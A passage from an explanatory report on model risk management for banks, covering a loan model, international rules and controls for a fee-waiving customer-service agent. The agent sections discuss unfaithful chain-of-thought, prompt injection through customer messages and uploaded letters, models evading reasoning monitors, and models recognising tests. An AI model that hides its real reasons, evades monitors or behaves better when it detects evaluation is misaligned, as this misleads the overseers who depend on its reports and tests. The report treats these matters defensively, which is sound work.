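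When the owner wants to retire the model, risk staff check the inventory to see whether anything else, such as the loan-loss forecast, depends on its scores. The data scientists can keep the old model as a challenger for its successor. The analysts have to keep comparing its predictions with repayments for another year, because loans approved on its last day won't be twelve months old until then.

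### Rules outside the United States

American regulators have loosened their expectations while several others have been adding to theirs.

| Rules | Who they cover | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Since April 17, 2026 |
| United Kingdom, SS1/23 | Firms with permission to use their own models to calculate required capital | Since May 17, 2024 |
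| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | From May 1, 2027 |
| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | In stages, from October 7, 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers and users of AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness | From December 2, 2027 |

#### United Kingdom

The British principles, known as SS1/23, apply only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models. The Prudential Regulation Authority still expects every other firm to manage its model risk, but not to follow these principles.

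The principles are more demanding than SR 26-2 for the firms they cover. The regulator expects each firm to make a named senior manager accountable for model risk management, assess itself against the principles at least once a year, and give validators a separate reporting line from developers and owners. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, such as software that recommends products to customers. The regulator also expects firms to ensure that development data contain no inappropriate bias, so a British validator has a clearer reason than an American one to ask about postcode and ethnicity.

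During the consultation, some firms objected that the senior manager's duties seemed to span both the first and second lines of defence. The regulator replied that the appointment does not change the duties of business, risk and control staff. The head of lending, for example, still answers for the loan model even though the senior manager answers for the whole framework.

The 2026 revision of SS1/23 was minor. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarifies that a firm doesn't have to meet the principles until twelve months after it gets permission to use its own capital models. Under a related change, firms with that permission should also assess their stress-testing models, which estimate how they would fare in a severe downturn, against SS1/23.

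The Prudential Regulation Authority's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two meetings with 21 firms, on October 20 and 22, 2025. The regulator's slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), report that some firms' inventories contradicted their policies. For instance, a policy might rate every machine-learning model as at least medium complexity while the inventory lists some as low. An internal auditor could find such a contradiction in an afternoon without knowing much about machine learning.

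The slides also warn that six-monthly monitoring may be too infrequent for models that recalibrate themselves. If the loan model retrained every month, it would change six times between reviews. The regulator suggests setting numerical triggers for a new validation, approving fallback models in advance and, in extreme cases, having a switch that turns the model off.

The regulator's position on explainability is stronger than most of the evidence justifies. It warns in its slides that methods such as SHAP, LIME and partial dependence are "likely to mislead" about which inputs matter, because they assume that inputs are unrelated to each other. The warning is based on research by two of its staff, Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, who compared the methods' rankings with a known true ranking. Some results placed the input that was actually 46th in importance among the top ten.

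That is a large error if the purpose is to learn what drives defaults, but less clearly one if the purpose is to describe the model. When two inputs are closely related, a model can rely heavily on the one that matters less to defaults, and a correct explanation of the model should then rank that input highly.

At separate roundtables in late 2025, several firms told the Bank of England that SS1/23 was a pragmatic basis for adopting AI. Participants also said that cautious second-line staff may delay new systems, and disagreed about whether that much caution was desirable. A delay can be justified, as when a validator holds the loan model back for a month to remove the collections calls. But if the model waits a month because only one person at the bank understands boosted trees, the bank has a staffing problem.

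#### Canada

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Like the British principles, it covers a model's whole life, from the reason for building it through review, deployment and monitoring to decommissioning. It makes review a separate stage before deployment, a step that a scheme of explaining, monitoring and auditing lacks. The amount of scrutiny depends on each model's risk.

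#### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines on October 7, 2026. They cover AI rather than models in general, and apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). A firm can adjust its approach to its level of risk. Firms remain accountable for models they buy, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), so a bank that licensed the loan model from a vendor would still be responsible for it.

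The start dates largely separate the requirements for roles from those for evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems begin on October 7, 2027. The requirements for controls over an AI system's life cycle, and for the skills and resources to run them, begin a year later. The draft of November 2025 had proposed a single twelve-month transition period. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists explainability, testing, monitoring and fairness among the draft's life-cycle controls.

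A bank in Singapore will therefore have to decide who is accountable for the loan model before it must have all the controls in place. This order is sensible because somebody has to choose which tests to run and pay for them. Waiting until 2028 to start on the controls would be risky, though, because the person accountable in 2027 would have little evidence to rely on.

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act is a law, not supervisory guidance, and it protects the applicant more directly than the bank. It classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

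The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds the loan model for its own use is both. As provider, it has to manage risks throughout the model's life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. As deployer, it has to monitor the model in use, assign competent people to oversee it, and assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before first use. Banks can meet some of these duties, including monitoring, through the internal governance that EU financial law already requires.

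Refused applicants also gain a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the model's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. US law requires the bank to give specific reasons for the refusal, but not to describe the model's role. A European lender that lets loan officers override the model will need records of both the score and the override to answer such a request.

The Act is weaker on independence. The provider of a high-risk system has to show that it meets the requirements before it goes into use, but for credit scoring the provider does this assessment itself. A bank could therefore comply without any outside auditor testing the loan model. The Act also doesn't specify whether the bank's own validators or its data scientists do the assessment, so banking supervision or the bank's own policy still has to require the separation between them.

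## Generative models and agents

The loan model turns each application into one number, and it returns the same number if the bank resubmits the application. Most of the checks described so far rely on this. Suppose the bank also wants a customer-service agent that answers questions by chat and can waive late fees. An agent is software in which a model chooses actions as well as producing answers. This agent uses a language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The bank buys access to the model from a supplier.

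When a customer writes, the bank's software sends the model the conversation so far, the bank's instructions and its fee policy. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up an account or waives a fee. The software carries out each request and sends back the result until the model returns a reply for the customer. The policy lets the agent waive one $40 late fee per customer in any twelve months if the customer has a good reason, such as a stay in hospital. Anything else goes to a member of staff. The agent handles 30,000 conversations a month and waives 2,000 fees, worth $80,000.

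### What differs from the loan model

The bank can compare the loan model's probabilities with repayments, but no later event shows whether the agent was right to waive a fee. The agent's output is also open-ended, so a single reply might waive the correct fee, give the wrong reason and promise a refund that the bank doesn't offer. Somebody has to read the conversation and judge it against the policy.

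The agent's answers also vary between runs. A language model writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time. It gives each candidate $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software usually picks one at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a setting that controls how strongly the software favours higher-scoring words. If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.25. A different word early on can change everything after it, including whether the agent waives the fee. Even at a temperature of zero, tiny rounding differences on the supplier's computers can change which word is picked when the scores are close.

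Because of this variation, a customer can improve their chances by repeating a request. If the agent wrongly grants a certain request 3% of the time, a customer who makes it in ten separate chats has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

The supplier can also change the model without the bank doing anything. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 through an online service and scored it at 75% on a measure where earlier researchers had got 39%. Young mostly suspects differences in the questions and the scoring, but lists an update to the model as another possible cause. A bank that compares this month's test results with last year's has the same difficulty telling whether the model or the test has changed.

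Finally, the loan model's probability has no effect until the bank acts on it, while the agent's request changes a customer's account at once. The OCC makes the same distinction in its 2026 framework for bank examiners. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

### Whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones

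The bank's data scientists have the loan model's trees, but a buyer of a language model normally sends text to the supplier's computers and gets text back. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data and methodology. The bank can still experiment from outside. For example, it could delete the sentence in which a customer mentions being a lawyer, rerun the conversation 100 times, and see whether waivers become less common. This resembles what LIME does for the loan model, but explaining one decision takes many runs.

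Reading the model's own account takes much less work. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count such an account as faithful if it identifies all the factors that causally influenced the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. An account can sound sensible without meeting this standard.

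Most experiments on faithfulness plant a hint in the prompt. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with an added line saying, for instance, that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

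Young extended the experiment to 12 models whose parameters are mostly public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In response to the five kinds that were added as text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and depended little on model size. The models acknowledged hints about stolen answer keys 79% of the time, but a professor's opinion only 54% of the time and a claim that they had given the same answer before only 36% of the time. This is bad for the fee-waiver agent, because customers' messages are much more likely to resemble the last two kinds of hint, such as "your colleague already agreed to this", than the first.

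The 36% is probably too low, though, because Young counts every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint, even if the answer would have changed anyway. The sixth hint only reordered the options and had little effect, yet answers still switched 186 times. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the "same answer before" condition would have happened anyway, the model acknowledged the hint in about half of the switches that the hint caused.

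Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers, using a cruder keyword search. On average, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning and 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but there is little reason for a reply to a multiple-choice question to discuss where the answer came from. Either way, a bank that stores only the agent's replies would lose most of the evidence. Even the reasoning may be uninformative if the model has already chosen its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on models' internal activity which found that some settle on an answer early and then keep writing steps towards it.

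A model can give a false account of how it does arithmetic. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the model's method resembled looking up the approximate sum of two numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model's stated reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful as far as it goes, because any short account of a large computation leaves things out. When they replaced reasoning that didn't mention a hint with three dots, the model's answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, so the answers depended partly on that reasoning. They also generated 128 answers per question to see whether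 the model would eventually mention the hint. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts.

The first result is a good reason not to dismiss stated reasoning. The second is less useful to a bank. If each account had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it 89% of the time, but a complaints officer who reads a single account of why the agent refused a waiver would usually miss the real reason. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or was a pattern of black squares.

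The two papers disagree less about practice than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all stated reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring. Barez and colleagues object only to relying on it without further checks, as 217 of the 1,000 recent papers they surveyed did. The agent's reasoning can therefore justify opening an investigation at the bank, and staff should do so if it contains the sentence "the customer is threatening to complain, so I will waive the fee". But if the reasoning cites only the fee policy, the threat could still be the cause of the waiver.

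Tools that examine a model's internals might eventually settle such questions, but so far suppliers are much better placed to use them than buyers. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the company's interpretability team has shifted towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A bank could reasonably ask its supplier what monitors of this kind it runs, but shouldn't count on them to stop a bad waiver.

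### Limits, filters and logs

The bank's most reliable control is in the tool that waives fees, which can refuse any request above $40 and any second request for the same customer within twelve months. This control works whether or not anyone understands the model. The limits belong in the bank's own software, where correct programming makes a forbidden waiver impossible. Putting them only in the model's instructions would just make one less likely.

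A limit per customer isn't enough. If the bank has 500,000 customers and someone posts a message online that reliably tricks the agent into waiving a fee, the bank could lose up to $20 million without the agent exceeding that limit. The agent normally waives about 67 fees a day, so a daily cap of 150 would hold the loss to $6,000 a day while staff investigate.

The bank must also decide which actions need a person's approval and which need only oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC uses "human in the loop" when someone approves an action before it happens, and "human on the loop" when someone watches and has the practical ability to intervene. At three minutes each, approving 2,000 waivers a month would take 100 hours and make customers wait, so the bank might require approval only for larger or irreversible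 actions.

In-line filters check each message before the customer sees it. A filter can block a reply that contains another customer's account number, or compare the reply with the agent's actions. If the agent writes that it has waived a fee but the tool has no record of a waiver, the filter can hold the message back. These filters work well for errors that a rule can describe, but are much worse at recognising a polite, fluent reply that misstates the policy.

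A log of actions should therefore record more than the conversation. For each waiver, it should include the account data the agent retrieved, the request it made, the tool's response, the versions of the model and instructions in use, and the agent's stated reasoning if the supplier provides it. An investigator can then check what the agent did without relying on its own description of its actions.

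Staff also need to read a sample of conversations. A random sample of 300 a month would contain only about 20 waivers, so the bank should sample waivers separately. It should do the same for refusals, because a customer with a good reason may have given up and paid. If the bank reads 200 waivers and 200 of the other 28,000 conversations, it has to weight each group by its real share of conversations before quoting an overall error rate.

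### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that the bank uses to assess another model's work. It can read every conversation, along with the fee policy and the log, and flag waivers that seem to break the policy. The bank then needs to know how often the judge is wrong.

To measure this, trained staff label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose they review 500 waivers.

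| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff consider the waiver wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Staff consider the waiver right | 46 | 414 | 460 |
| Total | 76 | 424 | 500 |

The judge agrees with the staff in 444 cases, or 89%, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree in 460, or 92%. Error rates are more useful than agreement here. This judge catches 75% of wrong waivers, wrongly flags 10% of right ones, and is correct in only 39% of the cases it flags. The bank shouldn't let it reverse waivers automatically, but reading 76 flagged cases to find 30 errors is a much better use of staff time than reading 500 to find 40.

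The bank can also use these error rates to correct the judge's totals. Let $s$ be the share of wrong waivers that the judge flags, $f$ the share of right ones that it flags, and $q$ the share of all waivers that it flags. If the true share of wrong waivers is $p$, then $q = ps + (1-p)f$, so

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If the judge flags 20% of waivers the next month, the estimate is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.75 − 0.10), or about 15%. That is roughly 300 wrong waivers out of 2,000, nearly twice the earlier rate of 8%. The estimate depends on how accurate the two error rates are. The 75% comes from just 40 wrong waivers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The true rate may also change whenever a supplier updates the judge or the agent, or when customers find a new way to persuade the agent. The bank should therefore label a fresh sample regularly and have two people label some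 of the same cases, because staff may disagree about what counts as a good reason.

Published figures suggest that judges need this kind of checking. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether reasoning mentioned a hint, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. Young had no human labels and compared two automated methods on the same cases. One used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, while the other searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. Overall, the single judge found that 69.7% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with 82.6% for the keyword and panel method. The results for individual hints differ far more.

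| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Part of the reason is that the methods measured different things. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The method also affects which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 under the keyword-and-panel method and seventh under the single judge. A bank that used a judge to choose between suppliers could pick a different one if it reworded the judge's instructions, and it would need human labels to know which choice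 was right.

A judge can also share the agent's weaknesses. If both use the same underlying model, a story that persuades the agent may also persuade the judge. Using a judge from another supplier reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A customer can also write a message addressed to the judge. The judge should check the logged actions and account data as well as the agent's reasoning. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests), its GPT-6.2 Astra model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

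### Auditing answers that vary

An auditor needs to submit each application to the loan model only once, but has to repeat each request to the agent many times because its answers can vary. If the agent mishandles a particular request 5% of the time, one run has a 5% chance of revealing the fault, while 60 runs have a 95% chance.

Repeated runs don't replace a variety of cases. Suppose an auditor writes 200 scenarios and runs each one 60 times, for 12,000 runs in all. If some scenarios go wrong nearly every time and others almost never do, most of those runs repeat what the auditor already knows. With $S$ scenarios, $R$ runs of each, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in results coming from differences between scenarios, the test is worth about

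$$\frac{SR}{1+(R-1)\rho}$$

independent conversations. If $\rho$ is one half, the 12,000 runs are worth about 390. To estimate an overall failure rate, the auditor should therefore use many scenarios and few runs of each. To find out whether one dangerous request ever succeeds, the auditor should do the opposite.

The same applies to paired tests for discrimination. An auditor might give the agent the same conversation under two different names and see a waiver with one name and a refusal with the other, but that could be chance. To detect a gap between waiver rates of 70% and 60%, the auditor would need about 350 runs with each name. It would be better to use 350 different conversations than to repeat one, because the agent might respond to names only when the customer's reason is weak.

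In a scenario test, a person or another model plays the customer over several messages, and the agent works on invented accounts in a copy of the bank's systems. One customer might claim to be a bank employee, another might ask again after every refusal, and a third might upload a hospital letter containing a hidden instruction to waive all fees. Afterwards, the auditor can check the accounts to see whether the agent waived a fee, which is a matter of fact even if people disagree about the tone of its replies.

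The results apply only to the version tested. For the agent, a version includes the supplier's model, the temperature, the bank's instructions, the fee policy, the tools and their limits, and the filters. A manager who adds "be generous to loyal customers" to the instructions creates a new version without changing the model. The bank should keep all these parts under version control so that every change leaves a record and the bank can restore the previous combination.

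Some suppliers let a buyer keep using a model version identified by its date for a while. The bank should use that option where available and ask for a contract term requiring notice of model changes. It can also watch for unannounced updates by running the same 50 scenarios 20 times each every night. If the number of wrong waivers goes from about 30 to about 60 in 1,000 runs, something has almost certainly changed. The rise can't come from a new mix of customers, because the scenarios stay the same. A new mix could, however, move the drift measures the bank uses for its loan model.

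### When a model recognises a test

All these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way with invented customers as with real ones. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). One such sign would be a model writing in its reasoning that the customer's story looks artificial.

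Suppose the agent recognises 80% of an auditor's scenarios as tests and makes no mistakes in them, but fails in 5% of the others. The auditor would measure a failure rate of 1%, and more runs would only increase the auditor's confidence in that figure. Real customers rarely look like tests, so the rate in use would be close to 5%. Out of 30,000 conversations a month, the bank would expect 300 failures and get about 1,500.

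A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. An auditor could compare the failure rate in runs where the reasoning mentions a test with the rate in runs where it doesn't. This comparison is only suggestive, since an elaborate trick is harder to resist and also easier to recognise as a test. The hint experiments also suggest that a model may respond to something without mentioning it, so an agent that doesn't mention a test may still have suspected that the customer wasn't real.

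A better approach is to make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The auditor can replay real conversations, with personal details replaced, up to the point where the agent made its decision. The copied systems should also look real, since an account number like 12345678 is an obvious sign of a test. The auditor can then compare the failure rate in the tests with the rate staff find in a random sample of live conversations. If the live rate is much higher for the same kind of failure, the bank should trust the live rate. The live sample will be too small to measure rare but serious failures, so the bank has to rely on permission limits to keep the damage from those small.

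### The exclusion in the US guidance

American banks have no model risk guidance that applies directly to an agent like this. The guidance of April 2026 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The regulators' stated reason is that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". In a footnote, they add that a bank's own risk management practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI.

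The guidance can cover one part of a process and not another. If the bank used a language model to read applicants' incomes from their payslips and passed the figures to the loan model, the guidance would cover the loan model but not the language model, even though income is one of the loan model's most important inputs.

Some people consider the exclusion sensible restraint. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the 2011 guidance was built for statistical models that give fixed answers, and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. It reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. Michael Hsu, Acting Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, also describes regulatory uncertainty as a barrier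 to generative AI in banking, especially in model risk management. In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, he recommends that regulators focus on outcomes. A detailed rule written in April 2026 might also have been out of date by December.

By contrast, RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticises regulators for leaving AI out just as banks were building it into lending, trading and risk management. The American Banker piece partly agrees. It supports dropping a framework that didn't fit but sees danger in not replacing it, particularly when several agents work together and one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

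Both sides probably overstate how much the exclusion changed. The April guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, so including agents would not have created a binding duty to validate them. Excluding them also left existing law in place. If the agent reveals one customer's balance to another, the bank has the same legal obligations as if an employee had done it. Stanley (2026) makes this point about risk in general in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, while accepting that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance.

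The April guidance's principles of independent review and effective challenge would suit the fee-waiver agent well, but a validator at the bank who wants to test the agent before launch can't cite them. The regulators could have applied these principles to all AI and left the methods open. That would have met most of the objections to rigid rules without leaving validators to argue on their own that the principles should apply.

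### OCC Bulletin 2026-54

By then, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had already made AI a standing topic in routine examinations, mainly to gather facts and without requiring particular practices, according to a Reuters report cited by Tolomia (2026). On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a fuller set of questions in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), which introduces a framework meant mainly for generative and agentic systems. The loan model stays under the April guidance.

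The framework has sixteen components in six groups, and a few appear in more than one group. The last column applies the components to the fee-waiver agent.

| Group | Components | A question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which fees may it waive, and for whom? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What could a mistake cost, and can the bank undo it? |
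| Control | Approval or supervision by people; cybersecurity; legal compliance; customers' privacy; management of data; model risk management | Can a customer's message make it ignore the policy? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who answers for wrong waivers? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience | Who takes over if the bank switches it off? |
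| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Has anyone outside the project tested the current version? |

Explainability has no component of its own, unlike monitoring, testing and independent challenge. Morrison Foerster lists explainability as one of several factors a bank may consider when classifying a system's risk. That seems about right for a purchased language model, because a buyer can currently learn little about why it gave an answer.

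Under the OCC's general principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. An agent that can waive only $40 fees, with a daily cap, would probably need fairly modest controls. If the bank later let it transfer $5,000 between accounts, the case for human approval and independent validation would be much stronger, even if the model were the same. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It also says banks may adapt validation to models whose answers vary or whose suppliers keep updating them.

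Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework sets no expectations for banks, which don't have to assess themselves against it. Examiners are supposed to adjust their work to a bank's size and to the importance of each use, and not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks will prepare answers to questions they know examiners may ask, so the framework is likely to influence them more than its legal status suggests. But it directs only the OCC's examiners, so it doesn't apply to the supervision of a state-chartered bank with the same agent, which answers to other supervisors.

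The framework therefore fills part of the gap left in April. It gives OCC examiners a common list of topics, but a bank can still decide that nobody needs to validate its agent before launch. An examiner who disagrees has to rely on the law or on general standards of safe banking. Harker (2026) had argued in September, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that examiners already had some tools for making sure these systems operate safely. Rules about suppliers may matter as much for a purchased model. US regulators have proposed new guidance on third-party risk and extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

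### Singapore's toolkit

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced an AI risk management toolkit on March 20, 2026, more than six months before it issued its final guidelines. A consortium of financial institutions and other companies had developed the toolkit in MindForge, a project led by MAS. Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a handbook on putting risk management into practice, with a supplement of case studies from financial institutions. The handbook covers traditional, generative and agentic AI, so a bank could use it for both its loan model and its fee-waiver agent.

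The handbook has four parts, which match the guidelines MAS had proposed. The first, on scope and oversight, covers who is responsible for AI. The second covers identifying where a firm uses AI, listing those uses and judging how much each one matters. For the bank, that would mean entering the agent in its inventory even though the agent doesn't produce a numerical estimate. The third part covers controls over the whole life of a system, and the fourth covers the skills and infrastructure needed to run them.

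Firms that run such systems know things a regulator may not, such as how often a supplier changes a model without warning. They also have an interest in advice that is cheap to follow, and they may be more willing to publish case studies of successful projects. MAS can partly correct for these biases because it plans to update the handbook as practice matures and to reflect its own supervisory expectations.

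## What the three checks catch and miss together

Most of the loan model's possible faults can be found with one of the three checks but not with another. The table below assumes that the people doing the checks are competent and have ordinary access. The data scientists have the finished model, the monitoring team has live applications and later repayments, and the auditor can submit invented applications and read the log of past decisions.

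| Defect | Explainability | Runtime monitoring | Output-based audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked data, such as calls from the collections team | Catches it, because the leaked input ranks at the top | Catches it soon after launch, because the field is zero for every new applicant | Misses it on old records, which contain the calls too |
| Spurious feature, such as past arrears that look safe because staff phone those borrowers | Catches it if someone knows which way the curve should slope | Misses it until staff stop phoning | Misses it unless the auditor thinks to vary that input |
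| Stand-in for a protected trait, such as postcode | Shows that the model uses postcode, but not whom this harms | Misses it, because the model behaves as its builders expect | Catches it if the auditor can estimate ethnicity |
| Broken data feed | Misses it, because the feed breaks after development | Catches it, because the whole batch looks different | Misses it if the auditor's own applications bypass the feed |
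| Concept drift | Misses it, because the model has not changed | Catches it late, when borrowers fall behind | Misses it without recent repayment records |
| Wrong target | Misses it, because a correct account of the wrong prediction still sounds sensible | Misses it, because analysts measure success by the same target | Catches it if the auditor chooses a different outcome |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Misses it, because the model is the same in every use | Catches it only if the new cases look unusual | Misses it unless the auditor asks who uses the scores |
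| Rare severe failure | May catch it in a model people can read, but averages hide it | Stops only the failures for which someone wrote a rule | Misses it without a suspicion or a huge number of tests |

"Catches" here means only that the evidence is there, and Kaur and colleagues' experiment suggests that people often overlook it.

The wrong target and the misuse are among the faults that the three checks are worst at catching. Yet a validator could find either one without running any software, by asking why the bank chose twelve months or where the small-business team gets its credit limits.

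### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose each check misses 20% of serious defects. If the misses are independent, a defect that escapes one check is no more likely than any other to escape the next. The share that escapes all three is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, or eight in every 1,000 serious defects.

Suppose that 10% of defects are invisible to all three checks, and that each check still misses 20% overall. Of 1,000 defects, 100 are invisible. Each check misses 200, so it must miss 100 of the 900 visible ones, or one in nine. All three miss a visible defect one time in 729, or about one of the 900. In total, about 101 defects (10.1%) go undetected, more than twelve times as many as before, even though each check's miss rate is unchanged.

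In general, if a share $c$ of defects is invisible to every check and each of $k$ checks misses a share $m$ overall, the share that all of them miss is

$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^{k}$$

This formula suggests where a bank should spend its money.

| Arrangement | Share of defects that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Three checks, each missing 20%, with 10% invisible to all | 10.1% |
| The same, plus a fourth check with the same blind spot | 10.0% |
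| Three better checks, each missing 15%, with 10% invisible to all | 10.0% |
| Three checks, each missing 20%, with 5% invisible to all | 5.4% |

Adding another check of the same kind, or improving the existing ones, barely reduces the number of surviving defects, whereas halving the blind spot the checks share nearly halves it.

The bank can't measure the blind spot by comparing its checks with one another. Suppose a model has 100 defects, ten of them invisible. The data scientists find 80 and the auditor finds 80, with 71 on both lists. The auditor has found 71 of the data scientists' 80, or 89%. If the bank assumes that the auditor also found 89% of all the defects, it will estimate the total at 90. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The two lists together contain 89 defects, so the bank would believe it had found all but one, when 11 remain.

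Planting faults in a copy of the model doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to think of a fault before planting it. Customer complaints, unexplained losses and other lenders' experience are better sources of evidence because they don't depend on what the bank's staff thought to look for.

### Why checks miss the same defects

When all three checks miss the same fault, the most common reason is probably that they rely on the same data. Suppose a bank's software records only the first applicant's income on every joint application. The data scientists train the model on these records. The monitoring team compares new records with old ones and sees no change. An auditor who works from the log finds that the bank refuses many couples, but their recorded incomes are low, so the refusals look justified. Comparing 50 records with the applicants' payslips would reveal the mistake.

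Sharing a target also gives the three checks the same blind spot. An auditor who takes error rates from the bank's own figures also adopts its twelve-month definition of default, and so misses the same errors as the data scientists and the analysts. The hospital score that predicted cost instead of health had this kind of flaw.

Checks can also share a supplier. Suppose the bank buys all its credit histories from one company, and that company sometimes merges the files of people with the same name. The loan model, the simpler model that the validators compare it with and the auditor's measure of creditworthiness would then all count one person's missed payments against another. A vendor that sells both the model and the software that monitors it also has a commercial reason to set the alarm thresholds high.

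Documentation is the easiest of these to overlook. The loan model's file might say that the training data exclude fraud, when the script dropped every loan on which the borrower missed the first payment. Some of those borrowers were fraudsters, but others had borrowed too much. If the validators, analysts and auditor all copy the definition from the file, they will leave out the same borrowers and their results will agree. They would notice the error only if someone rebuilt the training data from the original loan records.

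### The argument for separate roles

People can create a blind spot too, if the same person builds a model, explains it and decides whether it passes. The argument for separating these jobs has three premises:

1. People who build a model overlook or excuse its errors.
2. Separate reviewers see errors that the builders do not.
3. Reviewers can stop a faulty model.

If all three are true, separate review should prevent some of the harm from faulty models. If the third is false, the bank only gets a better record of what went wrong.

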